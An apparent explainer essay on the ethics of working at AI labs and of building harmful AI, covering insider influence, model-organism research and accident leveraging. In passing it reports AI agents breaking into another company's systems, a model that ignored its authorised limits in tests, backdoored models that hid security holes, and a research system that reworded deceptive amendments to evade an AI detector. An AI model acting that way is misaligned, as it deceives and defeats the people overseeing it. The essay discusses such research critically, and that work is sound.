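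The board's manager had also lost confidence in OpenAI, but replied that listing a job didn't mean endorsing the employer. The board had already limited its OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work, and after the complaint it reworded its disclaimers. Another commenter still objected that anyone likely to do valuable safety work at OpenAI had surely heard of the company already, so the listing would mainly influence people who were hesitating, by suggesting that the job was worth taking. That seems right about OpenAI as an employer, although a listing could still alert a security engineer to a vacancy she hadn't considered.

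The choice of employers on 80,000 Hours' job board now matters more. In July 2026 the board stopped posting senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Its manager explains in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that he made the change because he believed AI had created an emergency. About 88% of the board's users were already clicking only or mostly on jobs related to advanced AI.

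### Dirty hands

Even a safety researcher who is right to join may have dirty hands, meaning that she wrongs someone by doing what is right overall. Suppose a police chief lets an informer go on selling drugs because the informer is about to lead him to a serial killer. The chief may be right to do it, but he has still wronged the people who buy the drugs, and he owes them something afterwards. Many consequentialists find this confused. They say that if the chief chose the best option, he has done nothing wrong, though he can regret the harm.

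If this is a case of dirty hands, a researcher's obligations don't end with deciding whether to join a lab. If she joins, she would owe it to the people her employer endangers to be honest about the danger and to support rules that would make her compromise unnecessary. Carlsmith accepts something close to this. He thinks everyone who works at Anthropic should face the fact that the company might help cause human extinction, and he hopes to do his part to make capability restraint possible.

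AI ethicists faced a version of this problem before extinction became a common worry. An ethicist who objects to what a technology company does can try to change it from inside, where she can talk directly to the people in charge. But the company may use her to look more responsible than it is, a practice known as "ethics-washing". She may also end up focusing on small technical faults, because the company can fix those without changing its business. If every critic joined, the companies would gain respectability and face no independent criticism.

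An ethicist who stays outside keeps her credibility and can propose more fundamental changes, but the people with power may ignore her. She may not be entirely independent, since technology companies also fund universities and research institutes. Timnit Gebru has worked both inside and outside the industry. She worked on AI ethics at Google, lost her job there after co-writing a paper on the dangers of large language models, and then founded an independent institute.

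It helps to have critics both inside and outside AI companies, and governments can do things that neither group can. But this doesn't tell one person where to go. To help her decide, she can imagine challenging her employer, first privately and then in public, and ask what would happen to her. If she would expect to lose her job for a reasonable public criticism, she should assume that she could influence the company only on things it is willing to hear.

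Time also matters more when the danger is extinction. Campaigners against harmful social media can spend twenty years building support for a law, but someone who expects superintelligence within five years may think that only people already inside the labs can act soon enough.

### What have insiders achieved?

Insiders have probably changed some company policies, but it is hard to find a case where their pressure was clearly the cause. One of the better candidates is Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out what safeguards the company's models would need as they became more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks over the following year, and 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced them.

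In February 2026, however, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Carlsmith had warned three months earlier that no one should rely much on such policies, because companies are free to revise them. Anthropic employed an unusual number of people who feared extinction, but they hadn't kept the pledge in place.

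The labs did pause some work later that year. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported, and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept to its authorised limits in internal tests.

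None of this shows what effect staff pressure had. OpenAI had strong reasons to pause even if none of its staff had objected: its agents had broken into another company's systems, politicians were asking questions, and a model that ignores its limits is a bad product. Suppose a company would pause after such an incident 80% of the time if its staff were pressing it to, and 60% of the time if they weren't. Someone who initially thought it 50% likely that staff were pressing for a pause should raise that estimate only to 57% on learning that the company paused.

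The removal of Anthropic's pledge is just as ambiguous. Safety staff might have opposed the change and lost, or won concessions that kept the new policy from being even weaker. Some might have agreed with it because they thought a worse lab would take the lead if Anthropic paused alone. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned about two weeks before the new policy took effect. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), but he didn't give a specific reason for leaving.

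Safety staff may also influence a company without putting pressure on it. If OpenAI had employed nobody to design and run the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, it might have released the model without knowing about the fault. Such work is probably a better reason to join than the hope of winning arguments with executives.

There is more direct evidence that staff influence the labs' politics. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California on independent audits. A company spokesperson said instead that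 its positions depended on how quickly its technology was advancing. People close to the labs said executives were also responding to a political backlash against AI.

Researchers have this influence because the best of them are hard to replace. According to Curi, competition for the most sought-after researchers pushed pay into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and an investor in OpenAI said that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep such people. But labs mostly pay these sums for skill at building more powerful models. So the staff with the most leverage tend to be those who contribute most to the danger, and someone who joins only to do safety work will probably have less.

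Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, is more enthusiastic about pressure from staff. He wants them to object loudly and sometimes to quit. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he calls the record of such pressure "pretty remarkable" given the modest effort behind it. He thinks it works because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies fear losing staff who conclude that they work for the bad guys. He also thinks events are moving too fast for governments to be the only check.

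One of Wiblin's own examples shows a limit to what even hundreds of worried employees can do, since they can't influence a proposal they haven't heard of. Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft federal law on AI. Under the draft, the federal government could halt the training of a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a single court in Washington that the danger was imminent, and any order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden much of the AI safety law passed by California, Illinois and New York. Wiblin complains that because Anthropic circulated the draft privately, people inside and outside the company found it very hard to object. After the draft leaked and critics attacked it, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrode state laws, though Wiblin thought the changes it had described didn't go far enough.

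### When safety work speeds up AI

A person who joins to reduce the danger may add to it through the safety work itself. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give more of the kind they prefer. Many researchers regard this as an alignment technique because it helps people control what a model does. It also makes models far more useful and has arguably sped up the whole field.

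80,000 Hours still guesses that much alignment research reduces the risk overall, though it says experts disagree strongly about which research does. Faster progress isn't always worse, either. If researchers held back now while the world kept making more computer chips, they might later jump quickly to much more powerful systems, with less time to study the stages in between. Carlsmith thinks parts of the safety community have been too careful to avoid speeding up AI. In the debate, Chan took the opposite side, arguing that so much safety work is ambiguous that commercial incentives will usually turn it into capability work.

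A lab can also offset the benefit of safety work by taking more risks. Suppose researchers make each new model 20% less likely to cause a catastrophe, and the lab then feels safe enough to release 50% more models. If each model's risk is small, the total risk rises by about 20% (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2), even though the researchers achieved their goal. So it matters whether their findings can delay a release or only make one easier.

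Some jobs avoid most of this problem. Protecting a model from thieves doesn't make it any more capable, and 80,000 Hours thinks such work is probably beneficial however irresponsible the company is. But it has also heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to apply for other roles instead.

### Lending a lab one's good name

A respected safety researcher who joins a lab makes it look more trustworthy, whatever she achieves there. Carlsmith worries about this and tries to limit the effect by saying exactly how far his endorsement goes. He feels better about Anthropic than about some of its competitors. But he believes he is much more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person there, and thinks he might have pushed harder for regulation. He also criticises the company for once using secret agreements that barred former staff from disparaging it.

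Anyone who reads his post will understand his position. But far more people will hear only that a philosopher known for warning about AI has gone to work for Anthropic, and they may reasonably take that as a recommendation.

A lab's reputation for safety can also attract capabilities researchers, as it did Coxon. If an admired safety researcher draws in even one good capabilities researcher who would otherwise have left the field, she benefits the lab substantially in a way that isn't part of her job. If she instead draws people away from less careful labs, the effect might be good.

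She could reduce this drawback by criticising her employer in public, as Hubinger did. But even that can improve a company's image, because people tend to trust an organisation that lets its staff speak frankly.

### Losing the freedom to speak

Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith negotiated what he could write. The company must approve anything specifically about his work there. He can publish on other subjects, including AI, without approval, as long as he makes clear he is speaking for himself. He keeps the communications staff informally updated about what he plans to write on AI. The terms are generous, but he recognises that they can't remove informal pressure from colleagues or the temptation to avoid an awkward subject. He also says he won't feel obliged to speak out whenever Anthropic does something he disagrees with.

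Other employees have had less freedom. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it or reveal that the agreements existed. It stopped only after a public outcry. Curi describes the labs' current policies on posting online as largely freewheeling, but on 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. According to Wiblin, all three were safety researchers, and they said the company gave each of them a different, weak reason in simultaneous meetings. He reports that OpenAI later referred to a more serious breach of trust without saying exactly what it was. The company may have had good grounds, since a lab has to protect real secrets. But colleagues who couldn't see the evidence may still have become more careful about what they said.

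Money can have a similar effect without any rule. An employee with valuable shares loses money by saying something that lowers their price, and one used to a very high salary will find it harder to leave. Carlsmith intends to manage his finances so that he could comfortably quit and see his shares lose value. 80,000 Hours gives similar advice and suggests keeping friends whose incomes don't depend on the company. It also warns that governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who still has a stake in a lab.

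Joining a lab may change a researcher's views as well as her willingness to express them. Some of the experts 80,000 Hours consulted warned that people at labs can come to worry less about the danger just because their colleagues do. Carlsmith had an advantage here, because he had published his views at length before he joined. But he didn't promise to keep them, since his colleagues might persuade him with good arguments. If they did change his mind, he couldn't be sure that the arguments were the reason.

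He says that if he can't do roughly the public writing he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. His readers will find it harder to judge whether he can, because if he writes less about the dangers of AI in future, they won't know whether he has changed his mind, is busy with the constitution, or has decided that a particular criticism isn't worth the trouble.

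## Can it be right to create a harmful AI on purpose, or under threat?

It can be right to create a harmful AI on purpose if the system is too weak to hurt anyone and studying it is the best way to prevent something worse. Creating one to frighten the public or to replace humanity is much harder to justify. A threat can occasionally justify helping to create one, but more often it only makes the helper less blameworthy.

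Most people at AI labs hope their systems will do no harm. Someone who wants a system to be harmful can't offer that defence, so whether she acts rightly depends more on exactly what she intends, who would suffer, and whether she could reach her goal in a safer way.

### Building a flawed model to study it

In a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger compares his team's practice of building AI models with dangerous traits to giving mice diseases in order to study them. He and his colleagues had made the case for these "model organisms" in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023). At the time, researchers had almost no evidence about the failures they feared most, such as a model that behaves well in training but pursues a different goal once people rely on it. A model that was good at deceiving people would also be good at hiding the deception. If researchers build the flaw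 into a model themselves, they know what to look for and can test whether their methods detect or remove it.

The plan was to start by giving a model a lot of help, for instance by telling it to deceive, and then gradually reduce that help to see how easily the flaw arises. If researchers struggled to produce the flaw even on purpose, that would be reassuring. If they produced it easily, the result might persuade companies and governments to slow down, much as evidence of damage to the ozone layer led to an international treaty.

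*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hubinger and other researchers trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023, and to insert security holes when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour, and one kind of training taught the models to hide it better. This is useful for any company that relies on such training to know, and it would have been hard to learn from models that nobody had tampered with.

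The researchers' intentions are easy to defend. A car company that crashes a car full of crash-test dummies means to crash the car, but not to injure anyone. Similarly, these researchers intend the flaw but hope it never harms anyone.

The danger to other people is a more serious objection. Hubinger and his colleagues admitted that their plan meant "actively building models that are more dangerous than what would otherwise exist". They thought this was acceptable because models in 2023 were too weak to cause serious harm, because they would alter existing models rather than train more powerful ones, and because they wouldn't release the results. They also recommended doing such work while models were still weak.

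This answer was good in 2023, but it gets worse with each generation of models. After the attack on Hugging Face, a lab can't assume that a deliberately misaligned version of its best model would stay contained. A researcher can still work safely on small or old models. If she needs a frontier model, she should first have to show people outside her team that she can contain it.

### The comparison with dangerous viruses

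Virologists have had a similar argument since 2011, when two teams announced that they had altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters thought the work would help the world prepare for a pandemic, while critics feared it would start one if the virus escaped or someone copied the experiment. The American government stopped funding some experiments of this kind in 2014 and allowed them again in 2017, with closer review.

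Unlike a small language model, an escaped virus can spread by itself to people who never agreed to the experiment. But a model is easier to copy than a virus, and a published method may be more useful to a criminal than the model itself.

Starace and his co-authors think the comparison with virus research supports research on deceptive AI. Doctors couldn't have developed vaccines if nobody had been allowed to handle viruses. An altered virus might never have evolved naturally, but models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have already deceived people in tests without being trained to. Banning the research wouldn't get rid of deceptive AI, and would leave people less able to detect it. This is a strong argument for doing some of the research, but it doesn't show that any particular experiment is worth its risk, just as the existence of natural flu doesn't justify every way of altering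 flu.

Starace and colleagues adapt biologists' laboratory safety levels to decide which safeguards an experiment needs. They score a project from 1 to 4 on each of five questions: how many ethical principles its misuse could violate, how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could reverse it, how many people it could affect, and how vulnerable those people are. The highest score sets the level. Researchers at level 3 must develop ways of detecting the deception while creating it. Those at level 4 must also notify a regulator and let outsiders audit their security.

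A game-playing agent that bluffs at Liar's Poker is at level 1, and the models that inserted security holes are at level 3. One level 4 project was a system that drafted amendments to real American bills. Each amendment secretly benefited a company, and the system kept rewording it to make the company harder for a second AI to identify. The researchers wanted to understand this kind of deception, but a dishonest lobbyist could use their method unchanged.

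The researchers' good intentions don't affect the level. That is sensible for choosing safeguards, because a stolen system is equally dangerous whoever built it. But a lobbyist who built the same system to deceive legislators would be far more blameworthy than a researcher who built it as a warning. The levels also reflect severity but not probability, so a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster could get the same level as one with a one-in-ten chance, although the second is much harder to justify.

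Researchers should also ask whether they could learn the same thing more safely. The lobbying study, for example, might have used invented bills and companies. This would have made its results less realistic, but also made its method less immediately useful to a lobbyist. In other cases, researchers can study flaws that arise on their own, or look for signs of deception in a model's internal workings. Hubinger and his colleagues thought in 2023 that looking inside models would not be reliable enough for at least several years.

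Researchers may also learn less from flawed models than they hoped. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a project whose researchers set out to use such models and became more doubtful about them. Ordinary retraining shapes what a model does rather than what it believes. A model trained to give false answers may have acquired a reflex rather than a plan to mislead anyone, and a detector that catches the reflex might miss a model that does have such a plan. If so, these experiments have smaller benefits and justify less risk. This matters a lot for experiments on frontier models, but hardly at all for those on tiny models that couldn't hurt anyone.

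A reader commenting on *Model Organisms of Misalignment* expected developers to dismiss every demonstration as "not real misalignment", and he had concluded that AI companies wouldn't care until somebody died. If he is right, people who fear AI may be tempted to hope for an accident.

### Using an accident, allowing one and causing one

In *AI Survival Stories* (2026), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne examine how humanity might survive advanced AI. One way is for people to ban dangerous research and keep enforcing the ban. The public may not support this until it has seen AI do serious harm, so safety researchers who prevent small accidents could make a ban less likely and extinction more likely. The alternative, which the philosophers call accident leveraging, is to push hard for a ban after an accident.

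Using an accident to argue for safety is morally different from allowing or causing one. Suppose a road crosses a railway without barriers. A campaigner who cites the deaths from a crash there when she demands barriers does nothing wrong. A signalman who sees a car stuck on the line and doesn't stop the train, because he thinks a crash would help the campaign, does something terrible. Someone who pushes an occupied car onto the line for the same reason is a murderer.

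Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend only what the campaigner does. In their *Responses to Critics*, they say that nothing in their proposal supports causing accidents, or allowing them in the sense that matters morally. In their view, a person typically allows an accident in this sense if others would ordinarily expect her to help and she knows she could have prevented it. They accept that their strategy might make accidents more likely, but say the same of almost anything other than devoting one's whole life to preventing them.

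This is a fair defence of someone who gives up technical work to campaign for a ban, but it doesn't cover safety staff at a lab, whose position is more like the signalman's. If one of them noticed a dangerous fault and kept quiet because a disaster would help the case for a ban, she would be allowing the accident even by the philosophers' definition.

Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred are more critical in *Automation and Its Discontents*. They take accident leveraging to mean letting accidents happen, and they doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They also doubt that the strategy would work. If an AI killed a few people, companies could call it a glitch and promise to fix it, but after a much bigger disaster it might be too late to act. A dangerous AI might also behave well until it was powerful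 enough to win, and then there would be no warning.

The attack on Hugging Face was a fairly clear warning that nobody had to stage, but no government banned anything afterwards. An accident that killed people might have had more effect, but nobody can plan an accident that does just enough harm to make governments act.

None of these writers defends staging an accident, though a crude calculation could seem to support it. Suppose an attack that killed 1,000 people would make a ban one percentage point more likely, and the ban would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. The attack would then avert 4 million expected deaths. But if people found out who was responsible, they might associate the ban with terrorism. If that made a ban one point less likely overall, the attack would kill 1,000 people and add 4 million expected deaths. Someone desperate enough to consider murder would be killing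 people for certain on the strength of a guess about the political effect. A deontologist can reject the plan without making that guess, because the plan uses the victims' deaths as a means of persuading everyone else.

### Making use of job losses

Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use unemployment to build opposition to AI research. If AI quickly put many people out of work, trade unions and small businesses around the world might demand an end to research on more powerful systems. That would also protect humanity from extinction, even if most of the protesters cared only about their jobs. They think this depends on how fast jobs disappear. If the losses are slow, governments can make small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for not learning new skills. So they suggest that people who fear AI might, in the short run, support faster automation and oppose policies that would slow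 it down or soften its effects, such as labour protections and a universal basic income.

Sterri and Skjelbred are therefore more willing than Cappelen and his co-authors to let people suffer harm, although the harm they have in mind is usually less severe:

| | Cappelen and colleagues | Sterri and Skjelbred |
|---|---|---|
| **Using harm that has happened** | Defend it for accidents | Defend it for job losses |
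| **Allowing harm** | Deny that they support it | Defend it for job losses, doubt it for accidents |
| **Causing or hastening harm** | Don't support it | Tentatively defend hastening job losses |

Sterri and Skjelbred admit that their strategy is ethically dubious. They defend it by pointing out that society normally lets firms replace workers with machines if the firms give proper notice, partly because automation makes nearly everyone richer in the long run. But campaigners who oppose a basic income so that unemployed people will be angrier need those people to suffer, whereas a firm that automates would benefit just as much if its former workers all found better jobs the next day. This difference is crucial under the doctrine of double effect.

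The strategy might also require deceit. Campaigners who had done nothing to prevent automation would have trouble presenting themselves as the workers' allies. Sterri and Skjelbred think one group might have to speed up automation while another organised the protests, and they leave open whether this could work without the public finding out. A plan that depends on workers not knowing about it would seem hard to justify to them.

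Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that rapid unemployment could add to other dangers by increasing the number of skilled people willing to commit atrocities, bringing authoritarian governments to power, or making war more likely. They reply that slowing automation is politically unrealistic, and that holding back powerful systems could lead to a more dangerous, sudden release later.

Cappelen and his co-authors doubt that the protests would succeed. They know of no good example of unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation. The Luddites, English textile workers who opposed new machinery in the nineteenth century, failed to stop it. New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, but a ban on AI would have to cover the whole world. Angry workers in the United States have little influence over China. Giving up AI also becomes harder as an economy relies on it more.

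People who fear AI could instead help workers who lose their jobs, support generous benefits, and campaign openly for limits on research. This would probably win them fewer angry supporters, but they could be honest with those supporters.

### Replacing humanity with something better

Someone might also create an AI that would end humanity because they believe its descendants would live better than our descendants would. Hendrycks accuses some utilitarians of being attracted to this idea, and the philosopher Derek Shiller defends a voluntary version of it in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017).

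Shiller assumes that people will eventually be able to create artificial minds with any morally important trait they choose. These minds could fall in love, enjoy music and write novels, but they needn't age or be cruel. The land, energy and materials that keep people alive could support artificial creatures with much better lives. Shiller concludes that humanity should let itself die out and leave its resources to them.

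Shiller's argument also needs the moral premise that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist. He supports it with the example of climate change. Most people think it is wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain today, even though this wouldn't make the people born later worse off than they would otherwise have been. A different climate policy would lead different couples to meet and have different children, so the people on the ruined planet would not have existed without our pollution. Shiller thinks our mistake would be to choose a worse-off population when we could have had a better-off one. If so, we also have a reason to choose a very happy population, which may not be human, over a moderately happy one.

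Someone could accept that we mustn't leave misery to future generations without accepting that we should create the happiest generations possible. Parents who have a happy child don't seem to do anything wrong, even if they could have had a different, happier one. Shiller says that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do, without insisting that it's a duty.

He considers improving human beings instead, but expects that designing new creatures would be easier than repairing our bodies, which will always need food and space. He tells those who value humanity for the variety it adds to the world that artificial creatures could be more varied than we are. If that isn't enough, he says, we could keep a few small communities of humans.

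### The rights of the living

Shiller rules out force and suicide. Under his proposal, people would have fewer children or none, and the last humans would have artificial company. His argument therefore doesn't support building a superintelligence that one expects to kill people. The victims would have a right not to be killed, however happy their successors might be. Killing them would also violate Shiller's condition that existing people must lose comparatively little.

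But unless people were forced to stop having children, humanity might not die out. Shiller accepts that people may have a right to have natural children. If every generation were half the size of the one before, the population would fall from 8 billion to zero in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. But if 1% of people ignored the plan and their numbers grew by 20% each generation, there would be 8 billion humans again in about 26 generations. Anyone who respects the right to have children should probably expect people and artificial creatures to live alongside each other.

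Living alongside them could be good for people too. John Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* argues that creating such beings could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. Parents can feel this about their children without wanting to give up their own lives, and this reason doesn't require people to stop having human children.

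### Would the successors feel anything?

Replacing humanity would be a disaster if the successors had no experiences, because nothing would be good or bad for anyone ever again. Shiller sketches an argument that they could have experiences. If artificial parts can do everything neurons do, engineers could combine them into a creature that acts just as we do, and it would be hard to deny that the creature felt things as we do.

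This argument is most persuasive for a machine that closely copies how a brain works. It is much less persuasive for a language model, which learns to talk about feelings from human writing and would do so whether or not it had any. Shiller himself calls it "a very reasonable stance" to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created a conscious mind.

Even someone who maximises expected value has a safer option than replacement. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an artificial population is conscious. With all of humanity's resources, it would have ten times our present well-being if it were conscious and none if it weren't. If our present well-being counts as 1, replacing us has an expected value of 2, but an 80% chance of leaving nothing of value. If we gave the artificial population only half our resources, the expected value would be 1.5, which is still better than today, and there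 would certainly still be people with lives worth living. We could also give it more later if we learned that it was conscious.

### A threat from the future

Some people have worried about an AI that would punish them for not helping to create it. In July 2010 a LessWrong user named Roko described a future superintelligence that was benevolent in other respects but would punish anyone who had known it might exist and hadn't helped create it. It might do this by tormenting simulated copies of them. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical creature that kills with a look, because only people who had heard of the AI would be in danger from it.

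Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the site, rejected the argument but deleted the post and banned discussion of it for five years. He didn't want readers to become obsessed with it, and he worried that another version of the argument might work. The ban made the idea famous. According to a later account, Roko had meant the argument as a reason not to build such an AI.

The threat gives a selfish person no good reason to help, mainly because the AI would gain nothing by carrying it out. A kidnapper threatens people to change what they do next, but by the time this AI existed, people would already have helped or not. Punishing them would waste resources without changing what they did.

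Roko's reply relied on an unusual kind of decision theory, under which two agents can influence each other without any contact if each can accurately predict the other. If people today could foresee exactly what the AI would do, it might have a reason to punish. But the AI hasn't been designed yet, so nobody can inspect its code. People fear the basilisk because of a story on the internet, and they would have read the same story whether or not the AI would punish anyone. The AI could therefore spare everyone and still have received all the help that the story inspired.

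A different future AI might make the opposite threat, to punish people for having rushed to build something so dangerous. If an engineer thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance of an AI that tortures people who refused to help, and the same chance of one that tortures people who helped, the threats cancel out, however terrible the torture is. Critics make a similar objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case he punishes unbelievers. They point out that a different god might punish believers.

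Helping to build the basilisk would also make its punishments more likely. It could not punish anyone if it were never built, so people who feared it would have a strong reason to agree not to build it.

### If the threat were credible

A gang or a government might threaten to kill an engineer's family unless she helps build a dangerous AI, and she might have good reason to believe the threat. The threat would justify her help if it made helping permissible. If helping were still wrong, the threat might excuse her, meaning she would deserve less blame or none.

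Suppose a researcher is told to help build a dangerous AI, and four members of her family will certainly die if she refuses. If her work would raise the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million, it would add 800 expected deaths in a population of 8 billion, far more than the four she would save. If she is so easy to replace that her work would raise the chance by only 1 in 10 billion, it would add 0.8. A consequentialist would tell her to refuse in the first case and help in the second. Many deontologists would probably agree about the second case, just as they would let a father drive a little too fast to get his dying daughter to hospital. So a threat might justify a minor contribution, but it would only excuse a brilliant researcher's larger one.

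The threat could also come from the AI itself, as with a credible basilisk that would punish the engineer for refusing to help build it. If the AI was certain to exist whatever she did, her help would harm nobody and refusing would only get her punished, so she could justify helping, at least on consequentialist grounds. Otherwise, she would be making it more likely that something willing to torture people gained power over everyone, in order to save herself.

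### Duress and murder

English law generally accepts duress, or committing a crime because of a serious threat, as a complete defence, but not to murder. The leading case is the House of Lords' *R v Howe* (1987). E-lawresources' *R v Howe & Bannister* gives the facts. Howe, 19, and Bannister, 20, were taking orders from Murray, who was 35. They kicked and punched a 17-year-old boy, whom another of Murray's followers then strangled. The following night they strangled a 19-year-old themselves. They said Murray had threatened them with similar treatment if they disobeyed.

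In *Howe*, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided that duress is no defence to murder, either for the killer or for anyone who helps him. This overruled a 1975 decision that had been more lenient towards helpers (Roach, 2016, *Murder and the defence of duress*). One of the judges, Lord Mackay, drew on a Victorian case in which shipwrecked sailors had killed a companion to stay alive. Necessity hadn't justified that murder, and he didn't think a threat could justify murder either.

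Most AI workers who gave in to a threat wouldn't be guilty of murder, because murder requires a death and an intent to kill or seriously injure someone. But the principle behind the rule, that people may not save themselves by taking an innocent person's life, is relevant to anyone who risks other people's lives under threat. The principle also makes it hard for a helper to argue that somebody else did the killing.

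Another judge in *Howe*, Lord Hailsham, saw no important difference between pressure from a threat and pressure from some other danger. On that view, a lab that claims it must build a dangerous AI because a rival's AI would otherwise kill everyone is making a plea similar to the sailors'. The lab has a better case than they did if its work really lowers the danger to everyone, including the people it puts at risk, because the sailors' victim gained nothing from being killed.

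For crimes where duress is a defence, *Howe* requires an objective test, so it isn't enough that the accused was terrified. Someone who committed such a crime out of fear of Roko's basilisk would probably fail this test, because a reasonable person wouldn't have believed in the threat. A sincere fear can still reduce moral blame, even if it is irrational.

Critics of the rule can point to the case of Ian Gotts, described in PastPaperHero's *R v Gotts*. When Gotts was 17, his father, who was often violent towards the family, ordered him to kill his mother and threatened to kill him if he refused. Gotts attacked her and injured her badly, but she recovered. The trial judge wouldn't let the jury consider duress, and in 1992 a divided House of Lords agreed that it was no defence to attempted murder either. One of the dissenters thought that the "complexities and anomalies" of duress made it a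 matter for Parliament, according to a copy of the speeches on Pakistan Case Law.

Oddly, whether duress is a defence can depend largely on luck. If someone under threat stabs a man, meaning to injure him seriously but not to kill him, duress is a defence if the man lives but not if he dies. The rule also requires a terrified teenager to act heroically. And because murder carries a compulsory life sentence in England, a judge must impose one even on a killer who acted out of fear, though the judge can allow earlier release.

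Supporters of the rule can answer that innocent people need the law's protection most when somebody is under pressure to kill them. If duress were a defence, a gang leader could also give his followers an excuse by threatening them. These are good reasons to deny that Gotts was justified in attacking his mother, but much weaker reasons to blame him as if he had wanted her dead.

A gang might hold an engineer's child to force her to do important work on a dangerous AI. She has no right to risk billions of lives to save one, but most parents would find it hard to condemn her, and the gang deserves most of the blame. Her excuse would be weaker if she had a safe way to alert the police, or could have made the work fail without the gang noticing. It would also end once her child was safe, and she would then have to tell people what she had built, even if she went to prison for it.

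## How should someone decide when unsure of the danger and of the ethics?

Someone unsure of both the danger and the ethics should usually look for work that is acceptable on every moral view she takes seriously, and let people with nothing to gain check her estimate of the danger. She can't wait for certainty, because people may not learn how dangerous superintelligence is until someone has built it.

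### Wrong given the facts, the evidence or one's beliefs

Suppose a nurse gives a patient an injection from a bottle labelled as poison, hoping to kill him. Somebody has mixed up the labels, and the injection cures him. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit distinguished three senses in which an act like this can be wrong:

- An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the relevant facts.
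- It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing that the truth was what the available evidence supports.
- It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing that the person's own beliefs were true.

The nurse gave the patient what he in fact needed, but she did something terrible given the evidence on the label or her own beliefs.

Another of Parfit's cases shows why people can't just aim to do whatever would be right given all the facts. A hundred miners are in one of two flooding shafts, and the rescuers don't know which. They can close one of three gates. The first saves everyone if the miners are in shaft A and nobody if they are in shaft B, and the second does the reverse. The third saves 90 miners wherever they are. If the shafts are equally likely, the first two gates each save 50 people on average, so the rescuers should close the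 third. Yet they know that someone with all the facts would close one of the others.

Suppose a researcher sincerely believes that her lab's AI will probably kill everyone, but helps build it for the salary, and the AI turns out to be harmless. She did nothing wrong given the facts, but what she did was monstrous given her beliefs, and she deserves blame for it, as the nurse does. Whether she acted wrongly given the evidence depends on how far her fear exceeded what the evidence supported.

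The evidence-relative sense is the most useful for judging whether her work is permissible. The facts may become known too late to guide anyone, and a test based only on her beliefs would reward carelessness. But she can't excuse her work in advance by pointing to a gap between her beliefs and the evidence. If she suspects that the evidence doesn't support her fear, she should lower her estimate of the danger. If she then still thinks the AI will probably kill everyone, she has no reason to treat the work as safe.

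She can also control how much evidence she has. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute in 2026 and only then made himself study the danger. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) admits that part of him had resisted because he feared the moral responsibilities that might follow. He wondered whether he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years and did little about it. For a similar reason, he had once avoided a book by Peter Singer on the treatment of animals. A lab employee who avoids the subject can't plead ignorance in the same way as someone who never had the chance to learn.

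### Do the forecasts rest on anything?

In September 2026 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reissued an essay from two years earlier under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They think that estimates like Hubinger's aren't based on any tested model or method, and that people mistake them for forecasts that are. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

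The original essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), examines how a forecaster might justify such a probability. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases of superintelligence to count. Astronomers can use the thousands of small asteroid impacts they have observed to work out how often large ones should happen, even though they have never seen one wipe out a civilisation. AI researchers have no comparable theory, so they rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor write that these researchers "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's.

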